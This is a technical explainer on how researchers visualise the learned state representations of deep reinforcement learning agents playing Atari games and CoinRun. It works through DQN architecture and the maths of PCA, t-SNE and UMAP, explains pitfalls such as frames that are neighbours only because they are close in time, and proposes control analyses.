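# Visualising the Learned State Representations of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents

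## What a deep reinforcement learning agent computes from a state

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn more reward. Deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network with several layers to choose the actions. For each situation the agent meets, each layer computes a list of numbers from the list before it, and the last list determines the action or the probability of each action. Training determines how the network computes the lists in between, and their few hundred numbers have no labels. Visualising these lists, the agent's learned state representations, means turning them into something a person can inspect, in the hope of finding out which situations the network treats alike and which details of a scene it responds to.

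Most of the founding work dates from 2015 to 2020 and studies agents that play video games. The usual test bed is the Arcade Learning Environment, which emulates more than 50 games for the Atari 2600 console. Another common one is CoinRun, a game that Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues built for *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) to measure how agents cope with levels they have never seen. A program generates each level from a random seed, with the character on the far left, one coin on the far right and deadly obstacles in between. The agent is rewarded only for collecting the coin.

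### States, observations and values

At each step $t$, the environment is in a state $s_t$, its true situation. For an Atari game, the state is the content of the console's working memory, which is only 1,024 bits according to Such, Madhavan and colleagues in *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The agent never receives the state, only an observation $o_t$ made from the screen. An observation can be consistent with more than one state. For example, a still picture of a ball does not show which way the ball is moving. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues therefore gave their agent the last four frames together in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015).

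The agent then takes an action $a_t$, and the environment returns a reward $r_t$ and passes to the next state. The policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the agent's rule for choosing, written as a probability for each action. (The $s$ is a habit of the field. Papers write it in formulas even where the network receives only $o$.)

The agent's goal is a high return, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

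$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Mnih and colleagues set it to 0.99, so a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) used 0.999 for an agent that plays CoinRun, so a reward 100 steps away counts for about 90%.

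The value of a state is the return to expect from it under a given policy, and the Q-value is the same thing with the first action fixed in advance:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}[R_t \mid s_t = s], \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[R_t \mid s_t = s, a_t = a]$$

Averaging the Q-values of a state over the policy's action probabilities gives back its value. The gap between the two, $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, is the advantage of the action: how much better it is than what the policy does on average. If $Q^*$ stands for the highest Q-value that any policy can reach, it satisfies the Bellman equation, in which $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ an action available there:

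$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right]$$

An agent that knew $Q^*$ would only have to pick the action with the largest value in each state. Nobody can tabulate $Q^*$ for an Atari game, so a network estimates it. When a paper colours a picture by value, the colours show this estimate, which can be wrong.

### One screen through a deep Q-network

Mnih and colleagues built an agent called the deep Q-network (DQN). *Graying the black box* (Zahavy, Baram and Mannor, 2016) examines three Atari games in detail, including Seaquest. In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine, shoots sharks and enemy submarines, and picks up divers before the oxygen runs out.

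The raw frame is a colour image of 210×160 pixels. The console draws some objects only in every other frame, so the program first takes the brighter of the current and previous frame at each pixel. It then keeps only the brightness, shrinks the picture to 84×84 and stacks it with the three frames before it. The table below shows how the network processes this stack; the sizes in the last column follow from the filter sizes and strides.

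| Stage | Operation | Numbers it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Input | four grey frames of 84×84 | 28,224 |
| Convolutional layer 1 | 32 filters of 8×8, stride 4 | 20×20×32 = 12,800 |
| Convolutional layer 2 | 64 filters of 4×4, stride 2 | 9×9×64 = 5,184 |
| Convolutional layer 3 | 64 filters of 3×3, stride 1 | 7×7×64 = 3,136 |
| Hidden layer | 512 units, each connected to all 3,136 | 512 |
| Output | one linear unit per action | 4 to 18 |

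A filter is a small grid of weights that slides across the image, and the stride is how far it moves each time. At each position, it multiplies its weights by the numbers beneath them and adds up the products. After each layer except the last, a rectifier replaces negative results with zero.

The 512 numbers of the hidden layer are the activation vector $h(o)$, which papers often call the embedding of the state. From there to the decision is one short step. Each action $a$ has its own weight vector $w_a$ and constant $b_a$, and its estimated Q-value is

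$$Q(o,a) = w_a \cdot h(o) + b_a$$

The number of valid actions differs from game to game. Seaquest accepts all 18 actions that the console allows, according to the Gym Library, a documentation site for reinforcement learning environments, so its network has 18 outputs, one for each action. The agent takes the action with the largest output, except for a small share of random moves.

Training pushes the estimates at successive steps towards agreement. From a recorded step $(s, a, r, s')$ the algorithm forms a target

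$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'; \theta^-)$$

and changes the current weights $\theta$ to reduce the squared error $(y - Q(s,a;\theta))^2$. The weights $\theta^-$ are an older copy of the network that the algorithm refreshes at intervals. It draws the recorded steps at random from a memory of the last million frames, a technique with the name experience replay. Mnih and colleagues trained a separate network for each of 49 games, on 50 million frames apiece, about 38 days of play.

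During training, all positive rewards were set to 1 and all negative rewards to −1 so that the same settings could be used on every game. A Q-value therefore doesn't predict the score on the screen. In Seaquest, for example, an enemy worth 20 points and a rescued diver worth 1,000 both give a reward of 1.

### Actor-critic networks

A DQN has no separate policy and chooses actions from its Q-values, whereas an actor-critic agent has an explicit policy. The actor outputs the action probabilities $\pi(a \mid s)$, and the critic outputs an estimate of $V(s)$. Mnih, Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, typically used one convolutional network for both, sharing every layer except the outputs. A softmax, which turns arbitrary scores into probabilities, produces the policy, and a single linear unit produces the value. After a few steps of play,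 the algorithm adds the rewards received to the estimated value of the state reached, then subtracts the value it had estimated at the start. The result is an estimate of the advantage, and if it is positive, the algorithm makes the action more probable.

When a network outputs both a policy and a value, its last hidden layer has to serve both, so a pattern in that layer may belong to the policy, the value or both. In the CoinRun network of Hilton and colleagues, a single 64×64 colour image passes through five convolutional layers and two dense layers, of 256 and 512 units, to ten outputs, nine for the actions and one for the value. The value is unusually easy to interpret in CoinRun because each level has one fixed reward, so the value estimates the probability that the agent will reach the coin, discounted for the time it takes.

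Other designs complicate the comparison further, because "the last hidden layer" is not quite the same in all seven algorithms that Such and colleagues collected. Ape-X splits the fully connected part of its network into two streams, and Rainbow outputs a distribution of returns for each action.

### The activation matrix

To study a trained agent, researchers record its activation vector at every step while it plays. The vectors form the activation matrix $X$, with one row for each visited state and one column for each unit. The entry $X_{ij}$ is the output of unit $j$ for observation $i$. Zahavy and colleagues recorded the activations of a DQN's 512-unit layer for 120,000 states, and stored the game frame, Q-values, reward and action with each row.

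The rows of a convolutional layer's activation matrix can be defined in different ways. Hilton and colleagues used one row for each position on the layer's grid in each observation, and one column for each filter. Their matrix shows what a filter responds to, but not where on the screen it responds.

The later methods mostly start from $X$. A projection method such as t-SNE draws each row as a dot on a plane. Feature visualisation searches for inputs that increase the value of a column or a combination of columns. Saliency maps instead mark the input pixels to which an output is most sensitive.

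$X$, and so the picture made from it, depends on both the network's weights and the play during recording. The weights determine the function from observations to rows, which is the representation itself, while the play determines which observations get a row.

Some differences between rows do not affect the agent's choice. The 18 Q-values depend on at most 18 independent directions in the 512-dimensional space. A row can change along the remaining 494 or more without changing the current Q-values, but an ordinary distance between two rows counts all directions equally.

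### How an agent differs from an image classifier

Most of the tools for reading $X$ come from research on image classifiers, networks that learn to name the object in a photograph. Each training photograph has a label, such as "dog" or "teapot", so a researcher can check whether a map of the activations keeps dogs and teapots apart. Game screens have no such labels, so researchers instead colour the map by numbers the agent produces, such as its value estimate, or by features they extract from the game. Zahavy and colleagues extracted the submarine's position, its oxygen level and the number of divers on board from the raw frames. They found such features very powerful but acknowledge that they take manual work. These features also bias the search towards what the researcher already had in mind, because the colours will not show a grouping based on something nobody extracted.

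The agent's own policy also produces the data. In an example Mnih and colleagues gave in 2015, when the agent rates moving left as the best action, most of the samples come from the left side of the screen, and when it switches to preferring right, most come from the right. Experience replay reduces this effect during training, and the 2016 actor-critic work achieved something similar by running many copies of the agent in parallel. But neither method helps with an activation matrix that researchers record afterwards from continuous play. Neighbouring rows show almost the same scene, so 120,000 rows contain far fewer than 120,000 independent observations. Zahavy and colleagues point out that clustering algorithms typically assume independent data, and they modified theirs to take the order of the rows into account. The matrix also has no rows for states the agent never reached. Their Seaquest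 agent never collected more than two divers, so no picture made from its matrix can show how the network would represent a submarine carrying three.

A DQN's training target $y$ includes the network's own estimate for the next state, so it shifts as the network learns, whereas a classifier's correct answers are fixed before training begins. Raising the Q-value of one step often raises those of the next step too, which raises the target. The older copy of the weights is meant to slow this loop. What a visualisation shows therefore depends on when in training the network was recorded. The values that shaped the representation early on may be quite different from the final ones, and a pattern in the finished network may not have been there halfway through. Such and colleagues released networks from several points in training so that others could examine them. They also treat the representation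 as specific to a single run, since the same algorithm learns a different one when it starts from different random weights.

Game images also have limited visual variety. When Such and colleagues inspected the first-layer filters of their Atari agents, they sometimes found edge detectors like those in vision networks, but never as crisp, perhaps because the games lack the visual complexity of photographs. Hilton and colleagues suspect that their CoinRun network needs little visual ability because it can rely on shortcuts, such as recognising an object from a small configuration of pixels. These shortcuts work on images from the game but behave unpredictably on others, which is a problem for methods that probe the network with generated images. Position is also more informative than in a photograph, because the CoinRun character always stands in the centre of the view and coins never appear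 in the left half.

### The diver in Seaquest

In Seaquest, the submarine steadily loses oxygen and has to surface for air. If it surfaces with six divers aboard, the player earns a bonus. With one to five, the tank refills but the submarine loses one diver. With none, the player loses a life. Zahavy and colleagues use this rule to show why control is hard to learn from images, because only a few pixels show whether the submarine has a diver.

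Suppose two observations both show low oxygen and are identical except that one shows a diver aboard. If the diver marker takes up ten pixels in each of the four frames, the two inputs differ in 40 of 28,224 numbers, or 0.14%. This difference determines whether going up saves the submarine or loses a life, although a change that small would almost never alter the correct label for a photograph.

The output formula shows exactly what the network has to do about it. The agent prefers "up" to "left" when

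$$(w_{\text{up}} - w_{\text{left}}) \cdot h(o) + (b_{\text{up}} - b_{\text{left}}) > 0$$

This condition divides the space of activation vectors into two regions with a flat boundary. If the right action is "up" when the diver is present and "left" when it is absent, the two vectors must fall on opposite sides of the boundary, but they can be close together. Two neighbouring dots on a map can therefore stand for states in which the agent acts differently, so their closeness does not prove that the network has failed to represent the diver. A wide gap would also be little evidence that the diver affects the agent's choice, since the vectors might differ only in directions that leave the Q-values unchanged.

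The agent's score in Seaquest also does not show whether it represents the diver, because an agent can play that badly with or without such a representation. The DQN that Zahavy and colleagues studied reached about 5,000 points, against roughly 100,000 for human experts. They attributed the low score to how the game gives rewards. Shooting an enemy earns points immediately, while divers earn points only after the submarine has collected six and brought them to the surface.

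## How activations are projected onto a two-dimensional map

A matrix of 120,000 rows and 512 columns is too large to search by eye for something like the diver, so researchers usually begin by plotting each row as a dot on a plane. Ideally, two dots are close together when their activation vectors are. No method can achieve this for every pair. In *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, van der Maaten and Hinton (2008) point out that eleven points in ten dimensions can all be equally far from one another. On a plane, at most three points can be. Every map therefore distorts some distances, and the methods differ in which ones they distort.

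### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the simplest of them. Subtract from each column of the activation matrix its mean, and write $\tilde X$ for the result. With $N$ rows, the covariance matrix is

$$C = \frac{1}{N}\tilde X^{\top}\tilde X$$

For a DQN this is a 512×512 table of how strongly each pair of units varies together. Its eigenvectors $v_1, v_2, \dots$ are perpendicular directions in activation space, and the eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ is the variance of the data along $v_k$. Sort them from largest to smallest, and the new coordinates of row $i$ are

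$$z_{ik} = \tilde x_i \cdot v_k$$

Plotting the first two coordinates gives a two-dimensional map. The first 50 coordinates form a smaller matrix that retains a fraction $(\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_{50})/(\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_{512})$ of the variance.

A PCA map is an orthogonal projection of the data, so it can shorten the distance between two points but never lengthen it. Two dots far apart on the map therefore represent vectors at least that far apart, but two dots that overlap may represent vectors that are far apart in a direction the map leaves out. Van der Maaten and Hinton criticise linear methods for concentrating on keeping dissimilar points apart, when for data on a curved surface it is usually more important to keep very similar points close together.

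Researchers studying agents mostly use PCA to shrink the matrix before another method draws the map. Going from 512 dimensions to 50 discards the 462 directions with the least variance, which are not necessarily the ones that matter least to the agent. If having a diver aboard shifts the vector only slightly, and mostly along discarded directions, the states with and without a diver will nearly coincide before the second method runs. One could check for this by rebuilding the 512 numbers from the 50, passing them through the output layer and counting how often the preferred action changes. This check is an inference from the formulas, and the published recipes below do not include it.

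### t-SNE

Most maps of agents are made with t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding). It converts the distances between activation vectors into probabilities, does the same for the distances between dots on the map, and moves the dots until the two sets of probabilities roughly match.

For a row $x_i$, imagine drawing one other row at random, with odds that fall off with distance along a bell curve of width $\sigma_i$. The probability of drawing $x_j$ is

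$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-\|x_i - x_j\|^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(-\|x_i - x_k\|^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}$$

For a row with only three neighbours, at distances 1, 2 and 3, and a width of 1, the exponentials are 0.607, 0.135 and 0.011, which sum to 0.753. Dividing each by this sum gives probabilities of about 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01. The nearest neighbour has most of the probability, although the second is only twice as far away.

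The user doesn't set the widths directly but chooses a perplexity, which the algorithm then matches for every row by searching for a suitable $\sigma_i$:

$$\text{Perp}(P_i) = 2^{H(P_i)}, \qquad H(P_i) = -\sum_j p_{j|i} \log_2 p_{j|i}$$

The entropy $H$ measures how evenly the probability is spread. In the example it is 0.79 bits, so the perplexity is about 1.7, meaning the row effectively has slightly fewer than two neighbours. Widening the curve to $\sigma_i = 2$ evens the probabilities out to 0.49, 0.33 and 0.18 and raises the perplexity to 2.8, close to the maximum of 3 for three neighbours.

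Choosing the width this way removes the scale of the data. If the three neighbours were at distances 10, 20 and 30 instead, the same perplexity would require a width of 10, and the probabilities would be exactly the same. A sparse region and a dense one can therefore produce the same probabilities for the rest of the algorithm to use.

The next step averages the two directions of each pair, so that an outlier still has some pull on the map:

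$$p_{ij} = \frac{p_{j|i} + p_{i|j}}{2N}$$

On the map, where $y_i$ is the position of dot $i$, the similarities follow a Student-t curve rather than a bell curve:

$$q_{ij} = \frac{(1 + \|y_i - y_j\|^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k \neq l} (1 + \|y_k - y_l\|^2)^{-1}}$$

The map uses a different curve because a plane has far too little area for all the moderately distant points. The volume around a point grows with the tenth power of the radius in ten dimensions, but only with the square on a plane. An older version of the method used a bell curve on the map as well, and many weak attractions crushed the dots together in the middle. The Student-t curve has a much longer tail. Ignoring the denominators, the old curve $\exp(-d^2)$ falls to 0.018 at a distance of 2, while the new one reaches that level only at 7.3. Moderately dissimilar points can therefore be much farther apart on the map without an attraction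 pulling them back.

The mismatch between the two sets of probabilities is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \| Q) = \sum_{i \neq j} p_{ij} \log \frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

The t-SNE cost function penalises separating close neighbours much more than placing dissimilar points side by side. If $p_{ij}$ is 0.01 and $q_{ij}$ is only 0.0001, the map has separated two close neighbours, and the pair adds $0.01 \ln 100 \approx 0.046$ to the cost. If the values are swapped, the map has placed two dissimilar points together, and the pair's own term is about −0.0005. This second mistake still raises the total cost slightly, because the $q_{ij}$ must add up to 1 and a value that is too large for one pair leaves less for the others.

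To lower the cost, the algorithm repeatedly moves every dot against the gradient

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathrm{KL}}{\partial y_i} = 4 \sum_j (p_{ij} - q_{ij})(1 + \|y_i - y_j\|^2)^{-1}(y_i - y_j)$$

which pulls a pair together when $p_{ij}$ exceeds $q_{ij}$ and pushes it apart otherwise. The cost has many local minima, so the finished map can depend on where the dots started.

Computing all this for every pair is slow, because 120,000 rows make 7.2 billion pairs. Van der Maaten (2013) introduced two approximations in *Barnes-Hut-SNE* to speed it up. The program keeps only each row's nearest neighbours, three times as many as the perplexity (90 at a perplexity of 30), and sets the probability of drawing any other row to zero. When it computes the repulsion, it treats a distant clump of dots as a single heavy dot, a method astronomers use to simulate stars. With these approximations, mapping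 70,000 images of handwritten digits took 645 seconds, whereas he expected the standard version to take days.

His experiments started with the dots in a tiny random cloud and ran for 1,000 iterations. For the first 250, the program multiplied every $p_{ij}$ by 12, which helps produce a better overall arrangement. He found this more important for larger data sets, where clusters have less space to move around one another.

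### UMAP

McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018), in *UMAP*, derive a rival method, uniform manifold approximation and projection, from topology. They also describe what it amounts to in practice, which is drawing a weighted graph. For each row, the program finds the $k$ nearest neighbours and gives each a weight

$$w_{j|i} = \exp\left(-\frac{\max(0,\; d(x_i, x_j) - \rho_i)}{\sigma_i}\right)$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the distance to the nearest neighbour, which gets a weight of 1 however far away it is. The program then sets $\sigma_i$ so that the $k$ weights add up to $\log_2 k$, a target that McInnes and colleagues chose by experiment. The methods compare as follows for neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 3.

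| Distance | t-SNE probability, width 1 | t-SNE probability, width 2 | UMAP weight, $k = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.17 |

The weight from $i$ to $j$ can differ from the weight from $j$ to $i$, so UMAP combines them as one would the chances of two independent events:

$$w_{ij} = w_{j|i} + w_{i|j} - w_{j|i}\, w_{i|j}$$

Weights of 0.41 one way and 0.17 the other give 0.51. On the map, the similarity of two dots is

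$$v_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + a\|y_i - y_j\|^{2b}}$$

and the loss is a cross-entropy over all pairs:

$$\sum_{i,j} \left[ w_{ij} \log \frac{w_{ij}}{v_{ij}} + (1 - w_{ij}) \log \frac{1 - w_{ij}}{1 - v_{ij}} \right]$$

The first term pulls linked dots together, and the second pushes unlinked dots apart. In t-SNE, the repulsion comes from the shared denominator of the $q_{ij}$ rather than a separate term. UMAP is fast because it doesn't have to compute this denominator. It takes one link at a time, pulls the two linked dots together, and pushes one of them away from a few other dots picked at random.

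The two settings that matter most when reading a UMAP map are the number of neighbours $k$ and the minimum distance. A small $k$ brings out fine detail but tends to break the data into many separate pieces, while a large $k$ averages the detail away. The minimum distance fixes $a$ and $b$, which control how tightly the dots can pack, so how dense a cluster looks depends partly on the value chosen. UMAP normally starts from a spectral layout, a rough arrangement computed from the graph, rather than from random positions.

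### The recipes used on agents

Zahavy and colleagues used PCA to reduce their 120,000×512 activation matrix to 50 columns, then ran Barnes-Hut t-SNE on the result. Clicking a point in their viewer shows the game frame, and buttons step forwards and backwards along the trajectory. They also made three-dimensional maps with arrows showing the transitions. For their Atari Zoo collection, Such and colleagues also used PCA to reduce activations to 50 dimensions, then ran t-SNE for 3,000 iterations at a perplexity of 30. Their stored recordings cover 2,500 steps for each trained network.

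The settings, PCA to 50 dimensions and a perplexity of 30, seem to come from van der Maaten's earlier work, which used them for handwritten digits, small photographs and pictures of toys. None of those images came from continuous gameplay.

A fixed perplexity also covers a smaller share of the data as the matrix grows. Thirty neighbours are 1.2% of 2,500 rows but only 0.025% of 120,000. For maps of cells by their gene activity, *The art of using t-SNE for single-cell transcriptomics* (2019) reports that perplexities of around 1% of the sample size can be useful because they preserve more of the medium-scale structure. For a matrix as large as the one from Zahavy and colleagues, that would be 1,200. Whether the rule applies to agents as well as cells is an open question, but the comparison shows how local a map of 120,000 states would be at a perplexity of 30.

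### Reading size, gaps and layout

The size of a cluster in a t-SNE map is almost no guide to how spread out its activations are. Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016), in *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, made two clusters, one ten times as spread out as the other, and t-SNE drew them at about the same size. This follows from how the algorithm chooses widths, as in the example where distances of 10, 20 and 30 gave the same probabilities as 1, 2 and 3. A large cluster on an agent's map may therefore simply contain more frames, and its size is not evidence that the network draws fine distinctions among those states.

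The gaps between clusters are only slightly more reliable. In another test, Wattenberg and colleagues placed three clusters of 50 points so that one pair was five times as far apart as another. A perplexity of 50 showed the arrangement well, but at lower values the clusters looked equally spaced. With 200 points in each cluster, none of the perplexities they tried gave a good result. The original paper describes results as fairly robust to perplexity, with typical values between 5 and 50. That holds reasonably well for whether two well-separated clusters appear at all, but poorly for how far apart they are.

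A gap on the map can also be entirely false. *Towards a comprehensive evaluation of dimension reduction methods for transcriptomic data visualization* (2022) used a three-dimensional model of a mammoth, which a person can compare with its flattened picture. Several popular methods split connected parts of the animal into false clusters, and the t-SNE and UMAP pictures looked little like a mammoth. The same failure would be much harder to spot in a map of an agent's activations, because nobody knows what the 512-dimensional cloud should look like.

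Wattenberg and colleagues found breaks of this kind when they mapped a knotted closed curve in three dimensions, which resembles a stretch of play. At a perplexity of 2, three of five runs cut the curve where it has no break, while at 50 all five runs agreed. They also mapped 500 points drawn from a Gaussian distribution in 100 dimensions, which has no clusters, and at a perplexity of 2 the map was full of clumps. A perplexity of 50 can mislead too. When they nested a tight cluster inside one 50 times as dispersed, the map showed the outer points as a ring, which a reader could easily mistake for a one-dimensional structure.

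In standard t-SNE, the overall layout, such as which clusters lie on opposite sides of the picture, often depends strongly on the random seed, according to *The art of using t-SNE for single-cell transcriptomics*. Starting the dots at their PCA coordinates preserves much more of the large-scale arrangement and doesn't worsen the final loss.

UMAP has a reputation for doing better here, but the starting layout seems to matter more than the choice between the two algorithms. The brain-imaging paper *Multiframe Evolving Dynamic Functional Connectivity (EVOdFNC)* (2022), for example, prefers UMAP because it retains more global structure and varies less between runs. *Calibrating dimension reduction hyperparameters in the presence of noise* (2024), however, attributes the main benefit of default UMAP to its starting layout and notes that the two methods perform similarly from identical starts.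 *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* (2026) reran UMAP on blood cells from a random start and left everything else unchanged. The map split the natural killer cells into two groups on opposite sides of another cluster, though the two groups shared many neighbours in the original data. With the default start, these cells lay next to the T cells, many of which are their neighbours. Using UMAP is therefore not enough reason to trust the layout of an agent's map.

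The map mostly preserves local structure. Vectors that are close neighbours usually end up near each other, because both losses penalise separating them. Dots that are near each other are less reliably close in activation space, so claiming that two particular dots are similar requires checking the distance between their activation vectors. A cluster that keeps its members across several seeds and perplexities probably corresponds to a group of vectors whose near neighbours are mostly in the group. This doesn't explain why they are neighbours, and for an agent the reason may be uninteresting.

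### Neighbours in time

If a researcher records every step of play, the activation vectors most similar to a given one are likely to be those from the steps just before and after it. The DQN's training figures work out at about 15 steps per second of play, so the screen barely changes between steps. Successive inputs also share three of their four frames, although each shared frame moves to a different slot in the stack.

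At a perplexity of 30, Barnes-Hut t-SNE keeps 90 neighbours for each row. If these are the 45 rows before it and the 45 after it, they cover six seconds of play. When the submarine is in the same situation in another game an hour later, neither row is among the other's neighbours, so $p_{ij}$ is exactly zero and no attractive force acts between them. The map may then place the two rows in separate clusters even though their activation vectors are nearly identical.

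If the activation vector moves a distance $v$ per step along a roughly straight path, the 45th row on either side is $45v$ away. The vector from a second visit to the same situation then gets onto the list only if it lies closer than $45v$. If the path bends back on itself, the rows along it stay closer and the condition is stricter still. Recording every third step triples the spacing between rows and relaxes the limit to $135v$. The number of islands can therefore depend on how often steps are recorded, even when the network and the game are unchanged.

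UMAP can also draw consecutive steps of play as strings. It always gives the link between a point and its nearest neighbour a weight of 1, and in continuous play that neighbour will often be the previous or next step. The graph then contains long chains of links with this maximum weight that follow the order of play.

Colouring the map by value doesn't reveal whether a string of points is only a run of consecutive frames. Training pulls the value estimates at successive steps towards agreement, so they usually change gradually along a trajectory. A string of consecutive frames will therefore show a smooth gradient from low value to high. The order of play would be enough to produce this gradient, so it doesn't show that the network has organised its states by value.

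These arguments follow from how the algorithms work, so measurements would be needed to tell how badly any particular map of an agent is affected. Zahavy and colleagues adapted a clustering algorithm to ordered data, so that it assigns a step to a cluster partly by the steps around it. This suits their purpose of describing behaviour, but it does not remove the effect and, if anything, strengthens the influence of time. The brain-imaging researchers had similar data, since their successive samples come from overlapping windows and hardly differ. They averaged the UMAP layout over several runs, which makes it less sensitive to random starts but would not stop samples close in time from being neighbours, because they would be neighbours in every run.

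Activation vectors recorded close together in time really are similar, and it can be useful for an agent to represent a state much like the one that follows it. But it is a mistake to attribute a grouping to training if any recording that changes smoothly over time would have produced it.

### Controls

The easiest control is to find each row's 90 nearest neighbours among the activation vectors and calculate the share that lies within 45 steps of it in the same game. If closeness in time had no effect on which vectors were neighbours, that share would be under 0.1% for 120,000 rows. A share near 100% would mean that the map mostly shows the order of play. This control and the next two are inferences from the neighbour rule, and neither of the Atari recipes includes any of them.

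One option is to thin the sample. At 15 steps per second, keeping one row every three seconds would cut 120,000 rows to about 2,700, which is still plenty for a map. The Atari Zoo recordings are too short for this. Their 2,500 steps last less than three minutes, so the same thinning would leave about 55 rows, fewer than the 90 neighbours that Barnes-Hut t-SNE uses for each point at a perplexity of 30. The researcher would have to let the agent play for longer, or start many games and take a few rows from each.

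The alternative is to keep every row but exclude neighbours that are close in time. When the program searches for a row's neighbours, it skips rows within, say, 45 steps in the same game and fills the list from the rest. Two visits to the same situation can then attract each other however densely the researcher recorded. But a state that the agent met only once still gets a full list of neighbours, and both algorithms will treat the nearest ones as close even though none are similar. It makes sense to flag such rows by their raw distances to these neighbours.

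Wattenberg and colleagues recommend trying several perplexities and running each map until it stops changing, and their knot example shows why it is worth repeating runs with different seeds. Starting from PCA coordinates also has published support, as does a 2026 check that compares distances on the map with distances in the original data. Researchers developed these controls on toy data and cells, but they aren't specific to either. They can reveal faults in how the map is drawn but not the time problem, since a string of consecutive frames may come out the same with every seed.

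To find out whether training produced a pattern, a researcher has to map something that training did not shape. The researcher can apply the same procedure to the same observations, in the same order, using first the raw pixels and then the activations of a network with random weights. If the islands also appear in the pixel map, the screen alone can explain them. If they first appear with the random network, the architecture may be responsible. Only islands that require the trained network provide much evidence about learning. Proposing this as a routine control for agents is again an inference, but the necessary data and methods exist. The Atari Zoo includes untrained networks, and Such and colleagues already map the console's memory with t-SNE, though to compare agents.

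*Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (Touati, Rapin and Ollivier, 2023) includes t-SNE maps of the features that an untrained network and several trained ones produced for the states of a maze. The untrained network's map was close to a circle, perhaps because its feature vectors were all about equally far apart. Five of the trained networks, including an autoencoder, which learns to reconstruct its own input, produced a recognisable picture of the maze.

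The input in this maze was the agent's two coordinates, so the floor plan was present before any learning, and Touati and colleagues suspect that the autoencoder did little more than pass it on. An agent that used the autoencoder's features did poorly at reaching goals. Another agent did well with features computed from how states follow one another, even though the map of those features was unreadable. Overall, the researchers saw no sign that the methods whose maps looked like the maze performed best.

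## What maps of game-playing agents show

Mnih and colleagues included a t-SNE map of their DQN in the 2015 paper that introduced the DQN. They let the agent play Space Invaders, where the player moves a cannon along the bottom of the screen, shelters behind orange bunkers and shoots at rows of invaders. Two hours of play at 15 steps per second gave about 108,000 states. Each dot on the map is a state, and its colour, from dark blue to dark red, shows the agent's value estimate.

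High values appear in two separate parts of the map, one with screens full of invaders and the other with screens the agent has almost cleared. Mnih and colleagues attribute the second group's high values to the new screen full of targets that appears when the agent clears the current one. Half-cleared screens get lower values because less immediate reward is available.

Most neighbouring dots stand for screens that look alike, as the researchers expected. Some neighbours look different but have similar values, which interested the researchers more. These screens come from near the end of a level, when the bunkers no longer matter much. The paper describes this finding as consistent with the network learning representations useful for behaviour.

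### What the output layer guarantees

Part of this picture would appear whatever the network had learned. A DQN computes each Q-value as $w_a \cdot h(o) + b_a$, so for two observations $o$ and $o'$ the constant cancels:

$$|Q(o,a) - Q(o',a)| = |w_a \cdot (h(o) - h(o'))| \le \|w_a\| \, \|h(o) - h(o')\|$$

The last step is the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. The value estimate is the largest Q-value, and the largest of several numbers cannot change by more than the number that changes most. It follows that

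$$|V(o) - V(o')| \le \max_a \|w_a\| \cdot \|h(o) - h(o')\|$$

If the longest weight vector has length 2 and two activation vectors are 0.1 apart, their values differ by at most 0.2. In a stretch of Breakout that Mnih and colleagues plot, the value climbs from about 17 to above 23. On that scale, nobody would notice a difference of 0.2 in a dot's colour.

The inequality also gives a minimum distance between activation vectors. In a Pong example from the same paper, the Q-value of "down" falls from about 0.7 to −0.9 as the ball approaches and moving down would miss it. The activation vectors before and after this fall must therefore be at least $1.6/\|w_{\text{down}}\|$ apart.

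Smooth colouring by the agent's own value estimate is weak evidence that the agent has learned anything about value. A network with random weights also has a linear output layer, so a map of its activations, coloured by its own outputs, would tend to look smooth as well. Smoothness isn't guaranteed in either case, because a linear layer ensures similar outputs only for activation vectors that are close together, and t-SNE sometimes places distant vectors side by side.

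It would be better to colour each point by the discounted reward that the agent went on to collect. The output layer doesn't force neighbouring vectors to have similar returns, so smooth changes in colour across the map would be informative. The researcher would first have to thin the recording, because consecutive steps have similar returns as well as similar vectors.

The converse of the bound is false, since two states can have identical Q-values and lie far apart. Most directions in the layer don't affect the output. The Space Invaders map seems to contain an example, with full screens and nearly cleared ones in different places despite their similar values, so the position of a state in the layer evidently depends on more than its value.

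This makes the bunker screens more interesting than the colours, since similar values did not force them together. However, the researchers judged by eye how different the screens looked. Near the end of a level most of the invaders are gone, so the screens share a large black background and may already be close as raw pixels. The paper's figures include no map of the pixels or of an untrained network, either of which would help show whether training brought the screens together.

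### Human play on the agent's map

For a second map, Mnih and colleagues passed 30 minutes of human play through the trained network, then ran t-SNE on the resulting activation vectors together with those from two hours of agent play. The human and agent dots formed similar structures, with overlapping clusters. The researchers inferred that the representation generalises to data from policies other than the agent's own.

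They also say the overlap may arise because the agent goes through sequences of states similar to those in human play. This weakens their inference, because when a person and the agent reach nearly the same screen, almost any network will give the two screens similar activation vectors. Every level of Space Invaders begins with a full screen, so such matches must be common. Only human states unlike anything the agent meets can test generalisation, and these would tend to lie outside the overlap.

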